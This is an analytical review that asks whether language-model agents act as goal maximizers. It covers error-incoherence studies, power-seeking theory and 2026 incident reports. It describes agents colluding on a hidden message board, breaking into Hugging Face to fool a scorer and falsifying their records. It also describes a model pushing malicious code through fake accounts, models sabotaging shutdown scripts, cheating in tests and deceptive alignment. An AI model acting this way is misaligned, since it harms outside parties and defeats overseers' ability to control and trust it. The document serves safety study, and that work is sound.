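Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models did not become less consistent in their errors on the hardest questions.

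Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions by repeatedly stepping downhill. The transformers learned to predict each step as a string of digits, then had to generate 2,048 steps using their own earlier predictions as input. As the transformers grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

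This experiment is the closest to the maximizing claim, but it is very artificial. The transformers always picked the most likely token, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated runs. The smaller models' bias evidently came from a lack of skill, since it is implausible that their goal was a different point.

### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose two coding agents face the same 400 tests. Each passes most of them every time and fails a few at a fixed rate.

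| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that sometimes fail | 25 | 4 |
| How often each of those fails | 80% | 10% |
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Error | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent B is far more "incoherent" than A, yet it has a fiftieth of A's total error, with less systematic error and less random error. A third agent, which fails each of the 400 tests in 20% of runs, has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Its error-incoherence is also high, at 0.8, but its squared bias is the same as A's and its variance is 16 times as large. We can therefore infer very little about danger from the ratio alone.

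*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, makes this objection with a model whose variance is a thousand times its bias. The critic sees no reason to find such a model's "incoherence" reassuring. One of the study's authors replied in the comments that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not stay the same across copies or over time. This is a decent reason to want low *bias*, but not to rely on the ratio, which can be high even when bias is high. These numbers also don't measure how bad a mistake is. If B's rare failures delete a customer's database and A's misalign a button, B is more dangerous.

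The ratio is more useful for predicting whether repetition will help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging nine attempts by each agent would reduce B's error from 0.001 to 0.0002, but A's only from 0.05 to about 0.041. Averaging works better for answers than for actions, though, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

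### Disputes over what the study shows

The critique's main objection is to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective. An agent that fails at random once in 1,000 attempts is neither, but its error-incoherence is close to 1. A co-author agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

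The team then revised its wording. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The latest version limits this claim to their *failures* and mostly uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. They kept the prediction that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

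The two sides still disagree about how model size relates to coherence. The critique argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. An author replied that two of the three settings show a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the survey of impressions and the imitation optimizers, so the critique has the better case about working language models.

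The critique also objects that the study leaves out deceptive models, which behave well under test while planning to do otherwise. The author replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the measurements include the occasions when the model misbehaves, because a model that answered every benchmark perfectly would have no error to split into bias and variance.

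Hägele and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. A language model producing text is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes according to a rule, as a pendulum's does. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one. The researchers conclude that AI systems won't act as optimizers without considerable effort.

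According to the critique, systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet developers train them all the time. An author accepted the comparison and replied that this was the point, since every interesting property takes work. If so, the argument rules out only optimizers that arise by accident. Developers already do that work when they reward models for reaching goals.

Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests three explanations for the scattered errors: an agent may lose track of information it was given earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have everything it needs and choose badly. The post proposes to tell these apart by restating the lost information just before the decision and by giving the agent a way to ask for more. It predicts that lost information explains most of the rise in scattered errors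 with length. Nobody has run this test on the study's data, but the prediction is plausible for long sessions because restating an instruction prevented many of the unwanted deletions in the compaction experiments.

### Measuring the same answers differently

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure itself. In the comparisons of model size, each run gives a single letter. When a model's most common answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes, and the formula counts nearly all the remaining error as variance. They illustrate this with invented results for nine runs on a question with three options:

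| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 runs | 1 run | 0 runs | 1.000 |
| 1 run | 8 runs | 0 runs | 0.125 |
| 3 runs | 3 runs | 3 runs | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine is thus more "incoherent" than one that spreads its answers evenly.

Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 questions out of 100 and answers the other 50 correctly 70% of the time. It departs from its usual answer 15% of the time and is wrong 65% of the time, for a ratio of 0.23. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 questions and answers the other 90 correctly 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer less often, 9% of the time, but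 it is wrong only 19% of the time, so its ratio is 0.47, about twice the small model's.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original answers, including how often two runs disagree. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. This seems close to decisive against the idea that larger models are less consistent. The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, because the ratio rose on questions that take long reasoning, even though the lower accuracy on those questions would by itself tend to push it down.

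The same team also wrote 175 questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked 16 chat models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, each question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This rules out gross instability, but because the questions were short and had fairly clear answers, it can't show that the same models act consistently over a long task.

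Models fine-tuned on narrow data did much worse. The model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. This complicates the idea that such training draws out a single malicious character, since the result looks more like a shifting mixture of characters. That model's score on a mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points, so general damage to its abilities may explain some of the inconsistency.

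### Consistent errors without a goal

An agent can make the same mistake every time without having a misaligned goal, though Hägele and colleagues treat such bias as the sign of one. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 software-repair tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but on 19 of the tasks all five patches failed, and those tasks accounted for 68% of its failures. The five wrong patches for a task were also far more alike than patches for different tasks. The agent seems to have misread the bug report in the same way each time. Five runs are rather few, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all five in 59% of cases, but chance wouldn't make the patches so similar.

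Mehta also gave the models bug reports for bugs that were already fixed. In 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, they edited the code anyway. These edits are equally consistent with maximizing a goal of "submit a patch" and with a habit of responding to bug reports with patches.

Errors in perception can also repeat across runs. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models had to follow paths in images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. These repeated errors are unlikely to reflect a preference for those colours.

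Errors can also come from the task description. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that coding agents had written independently. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently, and many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification.

Variation is equally poor evidence against a goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, the path an agent takes. A maximizer needs only consistent outcomes, because several paths may be equally good. In Mehta's experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 27 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, although its patches varied more than any other model's. Sometimes variation is even the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat.

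Repeated runs of one task also can't show that an agent has the same aim in other tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently within a task but have no coherent strategy across tasks. If the measure is to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, the maximizing claim requires consistency across tasks, at least in the agent's aim.

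When an agent repeats an error, changing its instructions can help show whether it misread them or was pursuing a goal of its own. Graham and colleagues cite a case in which Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance largely disappeared. A model maximizing its own survival would have had no reason to stop resisting.

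## Incident reports and safety tests of working agents

In an experiment with a grid or an investment fund, the experimenter decides beforehand what the agent is supposed to want. After a real incident, investigators know what the agent did and have to infer its goal from that. This is harder, but the incidents are worth studying because working agents have real tools, can run for days and sometimes meet other agents. Several incidents in 2026 also left detailed records.

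### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* explains that each of the benchmark's 869 tasks gives the agent a program to attack and one vulnerability to use, and that the agent fails if it uses any other. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that it should only be able to get by breaking in. Agents can't do this for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended.

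The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

The obvious guess is that they wanted the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points to a different motive. METR, an independent evaluator, obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. It had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour:

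| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

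The agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag the wrong way. They broke into another company's systems largely to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

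This mistake doesn't count against their rationality, because whether an action is rational in the textbook sense depends on what the agent has perceived. The goal "pass the scorer" explains why agents that already had the right flag kept working for days, which "find the flag" does not. It also fits one agent's decision to remove a device it had set up to interfere with the scoring. The agent estimated that the device would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%, which is close to a textbook calculation of expected score.

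The goal "do what the user wants" fits the agents' behaviour much worse. The agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and one noted that the user had authorized attacks only on the target server. They seem to have treated the rule about which vulnerability to use mainly as a fact about what the scorer would accept.

We can't tell from the incident whether the agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. By his definition, a reward optimizer must prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Agents with impossible tasks never had the second option.

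Some evidence suggests that the agents responded to results. The busiest coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the benchmark's machinery, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. We wouldn't expect this from a fixed habit of hacking. But the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget rather than lost interest.

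Other details fit a maximizer less well. Many agents joined the attack with no clear idea how it would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. Over 90% of the 533 agents already well established on the message board took part, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

The agents worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could read both. One explanation METR suggests is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning text, which may have taught the agents that scorers ignore it. If that is right, training shaped what the agents tried to hide, even where their choice made little sense given their other beliefs.

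### Giving up a pass for the group

Many agents ran experiments that could wreck their own task and whose results only other agents could use. An agent that cared only about passing its own task would instead take information from the message board and give back as little as it could, but METR didn't notice agents doing this. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

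How much would an agent have to care about the others for this to be rational? Let p be its chance of passing if it carries on, N the number of agents that the experiment would help, and d the improvement in each one's chance. Let w be the weight that it gives to another agent's pass compared with its own. Ending the run is worthwhile if:

w × N × d > p

Suppose p is 5% and the experiment would raise the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each. Then N × d is 3, and any w above 1/60 is enough. The sacrifices are therefore strong evidence against "maximize my own pass", but in a group this large, even a very slight concern for the other agents could explain them.

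They are also compatible with the agents making no such calculation. A researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. One agent wrote that it "should obey collective", which sounds more like deference than calculation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't establish whether the agents valued each other's success or had learned a routine for teamwork.

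The counts are rough because METR had no time to check the labels in detail, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on that model. At least 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

The most informative experiment would have been to rerun the agents and tell them how the scoring really worked. An agent trying to pass should then have submitted its flag and stopped. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

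### Targets that the model called simulated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed an incident in its own tests that July. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting harm.

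"Get the flag by any means" is the natural candidate for a measure here. The tasks also had a flaw like ExploitGym's. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set them up incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions.

The main rival explanation is that the model cared about people but thought these people were part of the exercise. Suppose the agent gains b from an attack, loses h if it harms a real person, and assigns probability q to the target being real. It should attack if b > q × h. A caring agent could attack if q were low enough, but convincing it that the target was real should make it stop.

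AISI's replays come close to testing this. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The technical report on the replays, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The report found similar results in models from other companies.

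This greatly weakens the innocent explanation. If the model's belief about the target had kept its concern for people from affecting what it did, changing that belief should have changed the behaviour. The simplest conclusion is that h was small, at least while the model was working on the task.

But the people in a replay really are simulated, so a model that noticed this might reasonably have ignored the assurance that they were real, however bad its stated reasons were. The direct question may also have prompted a thought that played no part in the attack. Similarly, the grid agent that walked into a wall could say, when asked, that the way was blocked. A model following a practised routine for finding flags might never have weighed the harm, which is different from weighing it and judging it small.

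Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Given that information, even an agent that cared a great deal about real people could have attacked. These incidents are therefore much weaker evidence that the agent disregarded harm than the AISI case is, although the behavior looks similar from outside.

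Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays and more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If the models attacked less because they were aware of the test, the lower rate may not carry over to ordinary work.

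Counting how often models mention being tested won't resolve this. Apollo Research, an evaluator quoted by Forkast, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean either that the newer model is less aware of being evaluated or that its awareness is less visible.

The same problem affects every motive that investigators infer from reasoning text. Mythos 5's invalid justifications suggest that a model can write down a reason other than the one it acts on. The ExploitGym agents' reasoning seems somewhat more trustworthy, because they wrote about cheating with no apparent effort to hide it. Reasoning is better evidence still when an agent states a reason and then makes a sacrifice consistent with it, as when one wrote that its experiment would help only the others and then ran it.

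### Cheating in some runs and not in others

Incidents become public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Such incidents therefore seem extremely rare, but many of the transcripts probably gave the agent no opportunity to do anything comparable.

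Tests give a better idea of how often this happens, at least under test conditions. Another AISI study defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder reports that on cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 14.1% of 475 runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%).

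It is tempting to think that an agent which cheats in 10% of runs can't be maximizing a fixed measure, since it behaves well in the other 90%. But an agent that wants only to pass has no need to cheat when the honest route works. Here are two invented agents, each with 100 runs:

| | Cheats when the honest route works (90 runs) | Cheats when it fails (10 runs) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only to pass, tries the honest route first | 0 | 10 | 10% |
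| Takes shortcuts out of habit | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Both agents cheat at the same overall rate, but if the tasks became harder and the honest route failed half the time, the first would cheat in half of its runs, while the second would still cheat in about 10%. An evaluator could distinguish them by reporting the rate separately for tasks that the model can and can't solve honestly.

The ExploitGym agents look more like the first, since those that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Mythos 5's task also had no apparent solution. But a strict maximizer of passes would cheat *whenever* honest work failed and cheating offered a better chance of passing. If two runs reach the same point with the same information and only one cheats, an agent with a fixed measure must either rate the two actions equally or have reached different beliefs through random variation in its reasoning.

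Perhaps an agent's measure of success depends on the context. An agent might first try to complete its task, switch to fooling the scorer when the task proves impossible, and switch again to helping the group when it finds the message board. This explanation fits the Hugging Face incident rather well, but it comes close to assigning a new measure to each thing the agents did. To be useful, it would have to predict which contexts change the measure.

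Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI hadn't told the models in the July incident to stay off the internet. If a plain prohibition stopped most attacks, that would favour a measure set by context. The ExploitGym agents give reason to doubt that it would, because their instructions restricted them to one vulnerability and they spent days trying to get round the restriction.

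Habits learned in training probably explain some of what is left. One ExploitGym agent proposed on the message board to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. METR thinks it likely that the agent that vetoed the email also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would be strange for anybody to hold a measure that forbids a polite email but permits a break-in. It seems more likely that training had taught the model to refuse a familiar kind of wrongdoing, and that the break-in didn't trigger the same refusal because the agents had reached it one technical step at a time.

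## What the fit means for safety analysis

Many safety arguments require only a description of what goes into an agent and what can come out. For example, OpenAI meant the ExploitGym agents to work in isolation, but they had a way to exchange messages. This problem was plain to see and worth fixing whatever the agents wanted, which is still unsettled. The more alarming arguments assume that the agent is a maximizer, so they depend heavily on how well the rational-agent framework fits.

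### Arguments that need only the map

If an agent is a map from percepts to actions, a running agent can do harm only through its actions, and outsiders can steer it only through its percepts. A list of its inputs, tools and permissions is therefore useful whether the agent is a maximizer, a character or a bundle of habits. The list has to reflect what each tool allows, since a shell with network access is one tool but allows an enormous number of actions, including some that obtain further permissions.

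The argument about hostile text also depends only on the map from context to actions. If some text in the context could lead the agent to run a command, anyone who can put text there may be able to make the agent run that command.

### Arguments that need a measure

Arguments about badly specified measures need both the scoring claim and some process that favours high scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* collects several examples of such measures from older systems. Researchers who wanted a red Lego brick stacked on a blue one rewarded the height of the red brick's underside, and the system learned to flip the brick over. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, the system circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Another system was supposed to grasp a ball while people judged it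 on camera, and it learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball.

Choosing systems by their test scores can favor unsafe behavior even if the chosen system doesn't maximize anything. Suppose a company compares two versions of a coding agent by how often the tests pass. One version reports its failed repairs honestly and gets 70%, while the other edits the test after a failed repair and gets 100%. If the company picks the version with the higher score, it will deploy the one that hides bugs, even if that version acts purely from habit.

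### Arguments that need a maximizer

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because advanced systems would share certain "drives" unless people designed them carefully. The usual list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to fix auth.ts can't do so once someone switches it off, and the same is true of almost any other goal. Researchers call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same drives instrumental convergence.

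Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to agents that are strategic, intelligent and able to plan. These conditions are weaker than strict maximization, but they still require an aim stable enough to plan around.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into mathematics. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, over many possible reward functions:

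POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the state's power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

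Turner and colleagues prove that for an agent maximizing its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular dead end, such as shutdown. They define "most" by taking any reward function, assigning its values to the states in every possible order, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each option.

Suppose the coding agent can end up switched off, working on program A forever or working on program B forever, and the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Being off has the reward of 10 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With nine programs to work on, being off would be optimal in only one case out of ten.

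The proof makes several assumptions, and a language-model agent doesn't satisfy most of them:

| Assumption | Does it hold for the coding agent? |
|---|---|
| The states and actions are finite in number | Near enough |
| The agent observes the full state | No. It sees the files it opens and, after compaction, a summary |
| The policy is optimal | No. Agents often leave ability unused |
| One fixed reward function describes the goal | Doubtful. The goal arrives in the prompt, and a user can replace it |
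| Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally | No. Developers and users choose goals deliberately |
| Shutdown is one dead end among many places to settle | Doubtful. Every session ends, and ending with the bug fixed differs from ending without |
| Only the long-run average matters | Doubtful. Rewards in training usually stop when the session does |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They expect their conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Because the assumptions fail for this agent, the proof doesn't establish the conclusion for it, though the conclusion could still be true.

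*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed some of the assumptions, showing that the agent needn't be optimal. Its decisions need only be *retargetable*, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to choose shutdown, swapping some of them would lead it to choose something else.

Language-model agents seem very retargetable, since a new prompt gives them a new task. But a procedure that picks an end state at random is also retargetable. In the three-state example, it would stay on two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve staying on. So the result covers systems that don't want anything. The result also counts all settings equally, but users don't pick prompts at random.

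Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained agent. They assume it has learned a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If there are n other states it could keep returning to, and it cares enough about the future, at least n out of every n + 1 of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown. For n = 9, that is at least 90%.

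The first of these assumptions is more or less the maximizing claim itself. The random draw is hard to believe for a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing before being trained on rewards. The proof also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it met in training. This fits a coding agent poorly, because most of its work looks familiar.

Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, predicting that it will seek power may tell us little about what it will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes such an agent and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. If a coding agent is choosing between two edits to auth.ts, for example, probably neither gives it more power. Tarsney thinks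 the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

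He also objects to the counting. If we replace the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave, then by the same count most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same as being off, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

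Thorstad is less convincing about language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Claude Mythos 5 could also say, when asked, that its attacks would harm real people, but it attacked anyway. So a model's good answer about a plan is weak evidence of what it will do halfway through a task.

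### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make catastrophe *less* likely. Their main example is a simulated town in which each agent keeps a text file of its observations, goals and plans. One resident decided to run for local election and spent the day winning over his neighbours.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that language agents help with three safety problems. A developer can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" instead of devising a reward. The agent can use common sense to tell ends from means, so if its goal is to open chests, it won't keep collecting keys once there are no more chests to open. And people can read the agent's goals and plans.

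To show how much this might matter, they start from Carlsmith's estimates for the steps leading to a catastrophe, given that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. They then reduce the first three steps, once by a lot and once more modestly:

| Step, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
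| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The overall risk falls by a factor of 200 in one version and about 5 in the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions themselves, so the numbers illustrate the argument but don't add evidence for it.

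An obvious objection is that the written goal may not be what drives the model. One reply is that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to answer misleadingly. Another is that its weights don't change while it works, so any long-term scheme would have to be in the text file, where people could read it.

The first reply is out of date, because Codex's prompt describes the model's tools and permissions, and the ExploitGym agents knew a lot about their situation. The second reply gives some reason to doubt that agents will pursue elaborate schemes, but a tendency to hide failed repairs doesn't need a stored plan, because the same weights can produce it in each new session.

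The example of the keys hasn't fully held up either. Arghal and colleagues tested a grid agent that read its goal in plain language, and it still sometimes went for a useless key. A stronger model might do better, but a clearly written goal evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore everything else.

Reinforcement learning raises a deeper problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but developers now combine the two. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a model with a harmful goal could behave well during training because it predicts that its supervisors will penalize bad behaviour. The high rewards it earns would strengthen the goal, and the model would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. The goal in the agent's text file could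 look harmless throughout.

This story assumes much of the maximizing claim, including a goal that stays stable from training to deployment. The evidence for such goals in current agents is patchy, but reading the text file isn't enough to rule the story out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest some safeguards, such as having a weaker model grade each plan for danger, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of its model agree. Grading seems worthwhile, but agreement is less reassuring because copies of one model can share a mistake or a bad tendency.

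A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay points out that it doesn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. Another critic, Yum, worries that well-aligned systems would be more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replies that the argument was only about humans losing control of an AI system. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't address a large part of the risk.

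### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its post-training. They used 76 written scenarios that give a model chances to deceive people, evade shutdown or copy itself. In one scenario, the model manages a team, a member falls ill, and the model must send a progress report to a boss who may replace the model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed such behaviour.

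| Stage of training | Share of answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested it only at the start and the end. This is decent evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. In this case the developers rewarded correct answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding, which gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown.

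The absolute rates are uncertain because a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of space before proposing anything objectionable. The rates are also based only on the model's descriptions of what it would do.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models real tools in seven simulated office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The researchers then varied one condition at a time. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the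 shortcut.

The agents took shortcuts in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure could finish the job, and in 37 of 210 when it couldn't. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents used it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't. That difference is good evidence that usefulness matters, because a habit of taking shortcuts shouldn't depend on whether they work.

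The models took the shortcut 37 out of 210 times. A strict maximizer of task completion would have taken it far more often, unless it didn't find the shortcut or couldn't carry it out. In one blocked job, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so its results can't show whether that training caused the shortcuts.

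### Why a poor fit is no comfort

If the maximizing claim describes language-model agents poorly, the arguments from Omohundro and from Turner and colleagues are much weaker for these agents, but the other arguments still apply in full. An agent with no stable goal can still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. It can also run a clean-up command in the wrong folder, and scattered errors like this are harder to anticipate than consistent ones.

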